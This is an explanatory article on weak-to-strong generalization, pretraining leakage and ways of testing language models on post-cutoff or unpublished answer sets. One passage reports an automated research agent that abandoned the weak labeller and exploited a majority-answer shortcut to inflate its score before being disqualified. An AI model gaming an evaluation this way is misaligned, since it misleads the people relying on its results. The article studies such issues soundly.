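# Testing language models on answers they could not have copied: post-cutoff and unpublished answer sets

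## Why a model that outperforms its labellers may be repeating experts

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers make one in two stages. During pretraining, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts well across a very large body of text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, forum threads and code. During post-training, developers shape how the pretrained model behaves, using far less material. This material is often newer, and much of it comes from paid annotators. Some annotators write example answers, and others compare two answers and mark the better one. Their judgements are labels, which are targets that training pushes the model to reproduce. A labeller is the person or weaker model that supplies them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025)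 reports that Meta's Llama 2 chat models were trained on nearly 30,000 written demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data, if the developer's account is right.

Labellers make mistakes, and a model can be more accurate than they are. Wen and colleagues showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The people got about 60% right, while a pretrained model got 80% without any human labels.

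Suppose a hospital pays medical students to grade answers to clinical questions, and a model trained on the grades turns out more accurate than the students. There are at least two possible explanations. Training may have produced knowledge about medicine that the students lacked. Or the pretraining data may have included the textbook and many specialists' articles, and the grades merely steered the model towards answering as a specialist would. The accuracy score would be the same in both cases. The second possibility is inherited expertise, meaning ability that comes from expert answers, opinions or methods in a model's training text, and not from its labellers or any discovery of its own.

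### A weak labeller and a strong student

The best-known experiments on models that outdo their labellers began from a worry about supervision. People cannot reliably check a million lines of complicated code, so how would they train a system that writes it? No such system was available in 2023, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a stand-in. A small model took the place of the human labeller, and a large one took the place of the future system. Each experiment relied on fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a small dataset for one task, and it had three steps:

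1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels for one part of a dataset, then use it to label another part. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Fine-tune the large model on those imperfect labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

If training worked exactly as specified, the student would copy the small model, mistakes included, and score no higher. In virtually every setting it scored higher. Burns and colleagues named the effect weak-to-strong generalization and measured it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

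PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Say the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the small model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied the labeller perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as a student trained on correct labels would have a PGR of 1.

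All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. Results varied a good deal by task.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of an added technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 public language benchmarks | One of two classes, such as whether an answer is correct | Above 20% even with very weak labellers; often above 50% for the largest students | Median of nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the smallest labeller and largest student |
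| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest labellers; above 40% for some pairs close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size relay the labels |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two replies a person preferred | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | About 10–20% higher after extra training on the replies, without the preferences |

The jump to nearly 80% on the language benchmarks came from changing the training target. Instead of training on the weak label alone, the student trained on a blend of the weak label and its own current prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no. For the largest students, the prediction eventually made up three quarters of the blend. The student therefore improved most when the labels had the least weight, which is hard to reconcile with the labels being the source of the knowledge.

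Other details support this. Larger students reproduced fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to reproduce them. When the researchers wrote the weak label into each question, which made copying trivial, the average PGR with plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. But when they flipped correct labels at random, students with enough data became much more accurate than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. Random labelling errors are therefore one of several rival explanations for a student's lead, and this explanation doesn't require the student to have seen expert text.

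### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues raised the main objection to their own results, which they called "pretraining leakage". The pretraining text already contained human work on the tasks that was better than the weak labels. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the 22 benchmarks, were very likely in the GPT-4 pretraining data in some form. Other tasks may have appeared in online forums or in slightly different wording. Training on the weak labels may therefore only have drawn out what competent people had already written.

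Chess is a concrete example because the researchers describe the pretraining data. It included records of games, but only those between players rated 1800 or more, well above the level of a casual player. The records show the moves people played, whereas solving a puzzle requires finding the best move, so they are not an answer key. Still, a large student model that finds a better move than its small labeller has already been trained on good human play. In some cases, fine-tuning on labels from a much weaker model left the student solving fewer puzzles than it did with no fine-tuning.

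In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-3.5 talk like a pirate, using examples from a weaker model, Falcon 7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 some of Falcon's other answers as examples and asked it the same question. It correctly named Newman, in pirate style. GPT-3.5 had learned the style from its labeller but already knew the fact from pretraining, so it can beat its labeller on a film quiz without discovering anything new about film history.

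Somerstep and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which treats the strong model as a mixture of ways of responding and assumes that the mixture can already produce the desired behaviour. They prove that, under this assumption, relabelling the data with the strong model, as in the Newman case, improves on the weak labels. In their analysis, a strong model simply fine-tuned on the weak labels still picks up the labeller's errors, and their experiments support this. When asked for rhymes with "instruct", GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on Falcon's answers promised in pirate talk to instruct the user and gave no rhymes, whereas the unaltered model had listed several. This is a more pessimistic view of plain fine-tuning than Burns and colleagues' results suggest. The difference is probably due in part to the task, since a student can pick up more of the labeller's habits from free-form answers than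 from yes-or-no labels.

Burns and colleagues worried that leakage could make their results too optimistic. A future system's most advanced abilities might appear nowhere in human writing, and weak labels might not bring them out so easily. Leakage also means that a student outperforming its labeller is no evidence that it has gone beyond the knowledge of the people whose writing it trained on.

The researchers ran one check without the leakage, in image recognition. The labeller was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. The students used DINO, a vision system pretrained on images without category labels. The researchers trained a simple classifier on DINO's internal representations, using AlexNet's labels, and the larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can beat its labeller on a task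 whose answers were absent from pretraining. The experiment does not show how much of the gain on language tasks would remain if those answers were also absent from pretraining.

### How far the effect depends on pretraining

Later researchers have gone at the dependence from both ends, by taking away the labels and by taking away the pretraining.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models without providing any labels. Their procedure searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others, subject to simple rules of logic, such as that two different answers to one sum cannot both be right. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. On a benchmark of common misconceptions and another of school mathematics, the result matched fine-tuning on correct labels. The pretrained models therefore already had the ability, though plain prompting had often done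 no better than guessing. The procedure failed on a task the researchers built to defeat it, in which the model had to pick the "better" of two poems and the hidden rule was that better poems mention the sun. Pretraining cannot supply one person's arbitrary taste, but it can apparently supply most of what a model needs to tell a right sum from a wrong one, which leaves a labeller little to do except indicate which question is being asked.

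*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the supervision in label-free methods in general comes from the pretrained model. The last step of these methods uses no labels, but pretraining has already supplied a prior, a starting estimate of which answers are likely.

A student can still learn from its labeller as well as from its pretraining text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks and divided the test questions by which models got them right. On questions that the labeller got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The labeller cannot have supplied those answers. On questions that the labeller got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time,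 which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passing from the weak model to the strong one. Some of that 42.2% may be noise, because two fine-tuning runs of the same model rarely agree on every question, but it is too large to dismiss. The student's gain was also bigger on tasks where the weak and strong models' mistakes overlapped less.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.) The group found the basic effect on all 21 language datasets where it could be measured, but most attempts to strengthen it failed. The group thinks plain fine-tuning may already draw out nearly everything the strong model can do on such tasks.

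Yao, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of pretraining itself in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026). They repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on snapshots saved at intervals during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful, or more harmless. With the earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, the student failed to beat its labeller. Later snapshots did better, until the improvement levelled off. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the student's success correlated closely with how easily a simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal activity (R² of about 0.90).

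Their theory offers a reason. It treats each question as a point x in a space of d dimensions and assumes that the right answer, y = f(v*·x), depends only on where x falls along one direction, v*. The labeller uses a direction somewhat different from v*. The student starts with its own direction and adjusts it to fit the labeller's answers. If that starting direction is random and d is very large, it is almost perpendicular to v*, with an overlap of about 1/√d. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that such a student makes no progress toward v*, even with correct labels, when the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d.

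They model pretraining as finding the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction lies close enough to v*, the student starts inside a region where each training step tends to pull it towards the truth, in spite of the labeller's errors. The expected squared distance from the truth then stays below a weighted average of two quantities, apart from a term that vanishes as d grows. One is the squared distance at the edge of the region. The other is a floor,

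D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where φ bounds the bias in the weak labels, μ is the strength of the pull, G reflects the randomness of individual training steps, and δ sets their size. Training shifts the weight from the first quantity to the second. The student therefore improves and then stalls at a level that depends on how biased its labeller is, much as the snapshots did.

The title's claim that pretraining is a blessing seems right, but the evidence that it is essential is narrower. The mathematics covers a class of problems that the researchers chose because a student cannot learn them from a random start, so the need for pretraining is partly an assumption. The experiments on snapshots cover two kinds of preference judgement, but no mathematics or code. An early snapshot of a large model is also not yet a strong model, so its failure to outperform its labeller is not very surprising. Yao and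 colleagues cite theoretical settings where a student outperforms its teacher without pretraining, for instance because the student has greater capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) goes further by considering a student with exactly its teacher's capacity, in simple linear regression, where the limited number of labelled examples keeps the student from reproducing the teacher exactly.

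A second theory paper from May 2026, Awano and Suzuki's *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, is more specific about what pretraining and the weak labels each contribute. It assumes that pretraining has narrowed the search to a small subspace of s dimensions that contains the right direction, but has not identified the direction itself. The weak labels then identify it, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2), whatever the size of the full space. The paper proves that the student learns the direction from relatively few examples and keeps its other abilities, but not that it gets closer to the right direction than its labeller.

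A model can depend on pretraining without depending on experts. In Yao and colleagues' mathematics, the helpful direction comes from the questions alone, and DINO's pretraining also contained no answers. A few experiments train models that beat their labellers with no expert text to draw on. Pretraining text contains expert conclusions, but also many regularities from which a model might work out something that no expert wrote. A large language model learns from both, and PGR has no term that separates them.

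Recent work with the measure has the same limit. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a student on weak labels. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning published methods. The team took care that memorized pretraining data alone could not solve the test questions. That guards against recall of particular answers, but not against a general skill absorbed from expert writing. One of the agents' two best methods relied heavily on what the student predicted before any training, and it failed on code, where those predictions were poor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that stopped using the labeller altogether on mathematics problems after finding that the most common answer was usually correct. The team disqualified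 that entry, but it shows that a high score can depend very little on the labels.

A more direct approach is to ask questions whose answers cannot have been in the training text. A post-cutoff question is one whose answer did not exist until after the model's training cutoff, such as the result of an election held the following year. An unpublished answer set consists of questions whose answers somebody knows but has never made public, such as measurements still in a laboratory's files. An open problem is a question whose answer, as far as anyone can tell, nobody knows at the time of the test.

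## What a correct answer shows when it could not have been copied

Suppose a model finishes training in January, a country votes in March, and the model correctly names the winner without access to the news. If it gets many such post-cutoff questions right, and more than it would by guessing, something must connect its answers to results that came after its training.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle that narrows down what the connection can be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains, it applies to two events, A and B, that occur together more often than unrelated events would:

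p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

If A and B are correlated, then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. In the election case, the result cannot have caused the model's answer, and the answer can hardly have caused the result unless many voters acted on it. That leaves things that existed before January and influenced both, such as regularities in the world (governments tend to lose votes in a recession), published plans, and the opinions of people who study elections. Expert opinion usually connects an earlier cause to the model's answer, since the state of the economy affects both the vote and what pollsters write, and the model trains on what they write.

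The principle also implies that C "screens off" A from B. For example, someone who already knows whether the air pressure has dropped learns nothing more from the barometer. If expert predictions were the model's only source of information about elections, someone who had those predictions would likewise learn nothing more from the model's answers, which researchers can check.

A single correct answer is weak evidence, since a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. A test with a few hundred questions is closer to a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes it. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the outcomes and predicts heads for the next. Another writes down all 100 outcomes before anyone flips the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person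 far more, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. They don't show where the method came from, since the predictor may have worked out the physics of the coin or bought the list from someone who had.

*Large Language Models* (2024), by the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, states formally when a test score is free of leakage. Each text in the test gets a weight,

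q(T|D) / q(T) − 1

where q(T) is the probability that the text was in the training data, and q(T|D) is the same probability given that the researcher chose it for the test. If the weights, multiplied by the model's errors, come to zero on average, the score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on the wider population of texts. Documents that appeared after the model's release satisfy the condition, and so do confidential documents that never became public.

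The condition is weaker than it looks, because a random sample from a known collection also satisfies it. A model that had memorized half the collection would do about as well on the sample as on the whole. Its score would be accurate but would not show that half the answers came from memory.

### Six explanations for a correct answer

The simplest explanation for a correct answer is recall, meaning that the answer was in the training data. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions with different answers. Models that could complete more of the original riddles word for word also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88). When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

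Telling a model to disregard text it has seen does little to stop it from reproducing that text. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it to ignore everything after each bill's introduction, it still completed 330 exactly.

A model may also rely on a **near-duplicate**, a published case so similar that its answer carries over with little change. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for all of those in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these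 duplicates.

The team then fine-tuned models on reworded copies of half a benchmark's questions. Scores on the other half also rose, by up to 22 percentage points, but scores on related benchmarks mostly did not. So a question with no close copy in the training data can still be easier because other questions from the same benchmark have close copies there. A recent date doesn't rule out help from similar training examples either. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that accuracy on post-cutoff structures rose with their similarity to training cases.

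A model can also answer correctly by **repeating a published prediction**. If most economists expect a central bank to cut interest rates, a model that repeats their forecast will be right whenever they are.

Or the model may apply **expert methods to a new case**. It can inherit a method from expert text, such as a formula or a diagnostic procedure, and use it on cases that no expert has discussed. The explanations so far all involve inherited answers, which someone had already written down for this question or one close to it.

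In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found signs of this difference inside two models made by Cohere. For each of 80 questions, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had affected the model's response. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the other half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

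For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others, and many of them showed the procedure in formulas or code. The mathematics was easy, and the estimates rest on several approximations, so the result may not extend to research-level work. But it does suggest that excluding an answer from the training data leaves the model's way of reaching it largely intact, since a cutoff doesn't remove methods published long before it.

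The model may also have **averaged out its labellers' errors**, as the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments did when the errors were random. Or it may have **knowledge found in no expert text**, perhaps a pattern in raw records that no specialist had noticed. No test set detects such knowledge directly, so the case for it depends on ruling out every other explanation.

| Possible explanation | Post-cutoff questions | Unpublished answer sets | Open problems | Control to add |
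|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the answer | Exclude it, if the cutoff is right and the model cannot look the answer up | Exclude it, if the answers stayed private | Exclude it, unless a forgotten paper has the solution | Check dates, access and older literature |
| Transfer from a near-duplicate | Leave it standing | Leave it standing, unless someone has screened for precedents | Weaken it, since experts have usually tried the obvious precedents | Score of the answer copied from the nearest precedent |
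| Repetition of a published expert prediction | Leave it standing | Weaken it, if few experts have published guesses | Leave it standing for a yes-or-no verdict; exclude it for a full proof | Score of the best expert prediction from before the cutoff |
| Expert methods applied to a new case | Leave it standing | Leave it standing | Leave it standing | Keep the method out of the training data |
| Averaging-out of labellers' errors | Leave it standing | Leave it standing | Weaken it, since pooled guesses do not make a proof | Score of the labellers' pooled answers |
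| Knowledge found in no expert text | Leave it standing | Leave it standing | Leave it standing | None |

Open problems rule out copying more fully than other test questions do, but solving one doesn't establish how original the solution is. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that amounts to real research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

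### An invented example

A hypothetical test has 400 yes-or-no questions, 200 from before a model's cutoff and 200 from after it. All the numbers here are made up.

| Who answers | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers, one per question | 60% | 60% |
| Model | 75% | 70% |
| Experts' published predictions | Not scored | 70% |

The model's score falls by 5 points after the cutoff, which might mean that recall had helped it on the older questions. It might also be luck. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one set of questions to another. For a proportion p measured on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two separate sets, the squared errors add:

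√(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/200) ≈ 0.045

The drop is 5 points with a standard error of about 4.5, which is well within noise. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 4. For a 5-point drop to reach two standard errors, each set would need around 640 questions. A larger test would still have to account for how the questions are worded, because Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time* that a drop can appear or vanish depending on how researchers turn the same papers into questions.

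The model's 10-point lead over the labellers on the newer questions is better supported. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error is about 4.7 points, or roughly half the lead. But the model and the labellers answered the same questions and probably found the same ones hard, which would make the standard error smaller. For example, it would be 3.8 points if the model alone were right on 40 questions and the labellers alone on 20.

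That makes it fairly likely that the model is better than a single labeller, but a majority vote among labellers might be just as good as the model. If seven people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time. Real labellers share misconceptions, so voting would probably help less than this, and the researchers should measure how much it helps.

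The model and the experts both score 70%, although with 200 questions the 95% interval on the difference is about 9 points either way. The model's lead over the labellers may therefore come from expertise it learned from experts.

A model and the experts can have the same score but very different patterns of correct answers. If they gave the same answer to every question, the model would add nothing for someone who already had the experts' predictions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 116 of the 200 questions and be right on 98 of those, or 84%. The model's answers would then contain information that the published predictions lacked, even though its score was no higher. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) applies the same idea to forecasting by fitting outcomes to the market price and the model's forecast together.

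### Two baselines besides the labellers

Beyond what the labellers provide, the example needs at least two more comparisons, one with the best expert prediction available before the cutoff and one with the answer copied from the nearest precedent.

The expert baseline has a parallel in an old debate about what makes evidence novel for a scientific theory. On one view, evidence is novel if nobody used it to build the theory, and a sound training cutoff guarantees something similar for a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Musgrave proposed a stricter standard in 1974, under which a prediction is novel only if the best rival theory does not also imply it. Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit met this standard because Newton's mechanics did not straightforwardly yield the same result. In a test of a language model, the experts' published predictions take the place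 of the rival theory, so an answer the experts had already given is not novel in Musgrave's sense, even if the event is recent.

An expert who makes a prediction after the model's cutoff may draw on news the model never had, which would make the model look worse than it is. Researchers also need to choose their experts before the results come in, because with enough forecasters to pick from, the one with the best record afterwards will have been partly lucky. The choice of comparison crowd can reverse the verdict too. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a group of models that matches volunteers in a tournament may still fall well short of a live prediction market.

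To compute the precedent baseline, researchers copy the answer from the most similar case before the cutoff and score it. Chemistry has a standard way to do this. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) reports a test of language models on 150 molecules, with a baseline that predicts each molecule's properties from the most similar of 1,000 known ones. On a set of solubility measurements, copying the single nearest molecule gave a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. If a language model also reached 0.76 there, its score would not be evidence of any ability beyond looking up a similar molecule. On QM7, a set of calculated molecular energies, copying the nearest molecule gave 0.29, but averaging over 40 neighbours raised the correlation to 0.67. The baseline should therefore use whichever simple way of copying scores best.

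In other cases, it is hard to decide what "most similar" means. Two election questions may look alike but depend on different facts, and two mathematical problems with no words in common may have the same solution. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, tries to deal with this in advance by running AI models on candidate problems, partly to gain confidence that no closely related published proof will answer them (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

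A score that looks high can still be lower than a trivial baseline's. In the test by Ludwig and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time. But only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

### Whether using expert methods produces new knowledge

Suppose a model beats both baselines, and the most plausible explanation is that it applied expert methods to new cases. Has it gone beyond the experts?

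There is a good case that a model's correct answer to a new question is a new finding, even if the model used known methods to reach it. A radiologist who reads a new scan by textbook methods learns something nobody knew before, and we don't say she copied it from the textbook. Mathematicians likewise get credit for combining known techniques in a new way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who gives her pupils an accurate lesson on human evolution from textbooks she does not believe. Lackey argues that the pupils gain knowledge their teacher lacks. Critics reply that somebody earlier in the chain of testimony did know it. A model that outperforms its labellers by recalling a textbook is in much the same position as the pupils. But when a model uses an expert method to answer a post-cutoff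 question, nobody in the chain knew the answer.

The case against starts from the purpose of these tests, which was to find out whether a model can do more than the people it learned from. If the model uses a method it learned from them, they could have reached the same answer with enough time, and the model will probably go wrong where the method does. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the success of AI tools in mathematics depends crucially on theories that people "painstakingly built and rebuilt over the centuries". He describes the tools' training data as the product of that work.

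The objection that the model inherited its method from people matters little to a hospital that needs a scan read, because the hospital still gets a new and correct answer. The objection is much stronger against anyone who infers that the model will keep outperforming people where expert methods no longer work. Success with an inherited method is little evidence of that, and a test made up of questions the method handles well cannot provide more.

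A harder test would also withhold known methods. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed one called the "AlphaZero Test", after a program that learned chess without studying human games. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it, a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. Mathematicians already know that the conjecture is true, so a correct answer would be evidence only if it came with a proof. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the human proof also relied on a great deal of earlier theory. But if the prover succeeded, and that theory really had been withheld, inherited methods would be a poor explanation.

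## Training cutoffs and scores before and after them

A post-cutoff question rules out recall only if the model's training data end when the developer says they do. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most models, so they start from the developer's date. Developers publish this date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers don't offer the date as a guarantee that the training data contain nothing later.

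A cutoff date can also mean several things. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. An event from April 2025 falls after the first date but could still be in the training data, so only the second date is safe for a test. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that the model's coverage of some subjects stops in January 2025. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for stated cutoffs for ten models and found no overall date for five, all DeepSeek or Qwen models.

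### Why the stated date can be wrong

A model's knowledge of a subject may stop well before its stated cutoff, because a new crawl of the web picks up many old pages. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, and defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best. The training data of RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its data were versions from before 2023. Many came from web crawls, and deduplication had missed copies that differed slightly. Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, had an effective cutoff that matched their stated one, March 2020, because the Pile included that month's Wikipedia three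 times.

Training data often contains little about the last few months before a cutoff. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, found that some models' scores fell before their stated cutoffs. They suggest that events take time to become widely documented, so a model whose training ends soon after an event is trained on little text about it. This weakens a comparison of scores before and after the cutoff, because some of the "before" answers were hardly in the training data. It is not a problem for a test made up only of post-cutoff questions.

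The opposite error, a stated cutoff that is too early, is more serious because the model may have trained on the test answers. A developer may state the cutoff of the pretraining data and then post-train the model on newer material, such as recent judgements from annotators. Paleka and colleagues found a possible case in GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

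A model can also get facts from after its cutoff without any training, through the system prompt, the standing instructions that companies put before each conversation. According to Paleka and colleagues, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

A company may also replace a model without changing its name. Paleka and colleagues think this is rare, because the vast majority of providers label each version and don't alter that version after release. Still, a test of a model on a company's servers is hard to interpret later unless the researchers recorded the version and the date of access, as Li and colleagues did.

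A fixed version of a model cannot have been trained on text that appeared after its release, although a system prompt can still give it later information. Using the release date as the dividing line leaves fewer usable questions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, whose stated cutoff is June 2026, testers would have to discard everything up to its release on October 7. A developer can avoid much of the doubt by training a model only on text from before a chosen date, but anyone testing an existing model has to estimate where its knowledge stops.

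### Estimating a cutoff from a model's answers

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. The paper instead tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could reliably have known the answers in advance. Each answer was scored from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates where the average score shifted. For Grok-4, it found a shift in late 2024, in line with the company's date.

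Other models' results were harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on those up to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. The second break fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an earlier phase of training. But their results show a break one week later for models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase within a week of each other. A change in the difficulty of the questions would better explain the similar dates, as would a web crawl that all four companies used.

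Developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared date, so a model may refuse a question even if the answer was in its pretraining data. Grok-4 refused 6.5% of questions about events before its first break and 77% of questions about events after its last. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model choose one of four answers, although it can then get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing.

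Their benchmark has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about facts such as the day on which a stock index reached its monthly low. They fit a curve with three parts to the monthly scores: a high level H up to month S, a straight decline, and a low level L from month B onwards. During the decline, the expected accuracy in month t is

L + (H − L) × (B − t)/(B − S)

The procedure tries every permitted pair of S and B and keeps the pair that fits best. B is the estimated point where the model's financial knowledge ends.

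| Model | What the developer states | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Knowledge to April 30, 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge to February 16, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Knowledge to March 2026, less in some subjects | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Knowledge and training data to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reliable knowledge to February 2025, training data to July 2025 | February 2025 |
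| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | No overall date | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No date | March 2026 |

The two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol, seem to know about events after their stated cutoffs, but the evidence is better for Astra. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, Astra's estimated cutoff hardly moved, so questions from May 2026 are probably unsafe for it. Sol's estimated cutoff ranged from March to June, and March would be consistent with its stated date. The range for Haiku 4.5 was wider, from July 2024 to April 2025, because the model knew little about finance even before its cutoff. Its accuracy fell only from 37.0% in the month before the drop to 27.2% in the month after, which made the drop hard to date.

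A model's cutoff date, even if correct, isn't enough to tell which answers the model can recall. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked five models about events from before all their stated cutoffs. Without any help, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. The "before" group in any comparison therefore mixes answers the model can recall with answers it can't, in proportions that differ between models.

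### How to compare scores before and after a cutoff

If a model has memorized answers from its training data, its score should fall on questions whose answers appeared later. Researchers apply this reasoning to programming problems and research papers, as well as to backtests of forecasts and to protein structures sorted by release date. A careful version has four steps:

1. Collect questions in the same way throughout a period that extends well beyond the cutoff on both sides, and date each question by when its answer became public.
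2. Set aside the months around the cutoff, where the model's coverage is uncertain.
3. Put the questions to the model without letting it search the web, and average its scores on each side.
4. Put the same questions to a control, such as an older model trained before any of the answers existed, and subtract its change from the model's.

The fourth step matters because the later questions may be harder. In Li and colleagues' data, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 10.1 points lower in the last four months of its test period than in the first four. Four older Qwen models, released before the period began, scored 3.9 points lower on the same questions. Subtracting their drop leaves 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 10.5. For Sol, the older models' drop accounted for only 3.3 points of a 46.8-point fall. This correction may be too small, since the older models scored close to the 25% expected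 from guessing and their scores had little room to fall.

A second experiment in the same study shows that a comparison without a control can mislead. The researchers gave the models financial documents and asked them to predict companies' earnings per share for the next quarter. Sol's average error more than doubled for results published after its measured cutoff, which could mean that it had memorized the earlier results. But errors also grew for an older model and for simple extrapolation from past earnings. After subtracting the older model's change, the researchers found no clear difference. They did find a clear difference when they gave Sol no documents and asked it to recall the earnings. Its success rate fell from 87% before the cutoff to 31% after it, and 47 points of that drop remained after the same correction.

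### Early comparisons with programming problems

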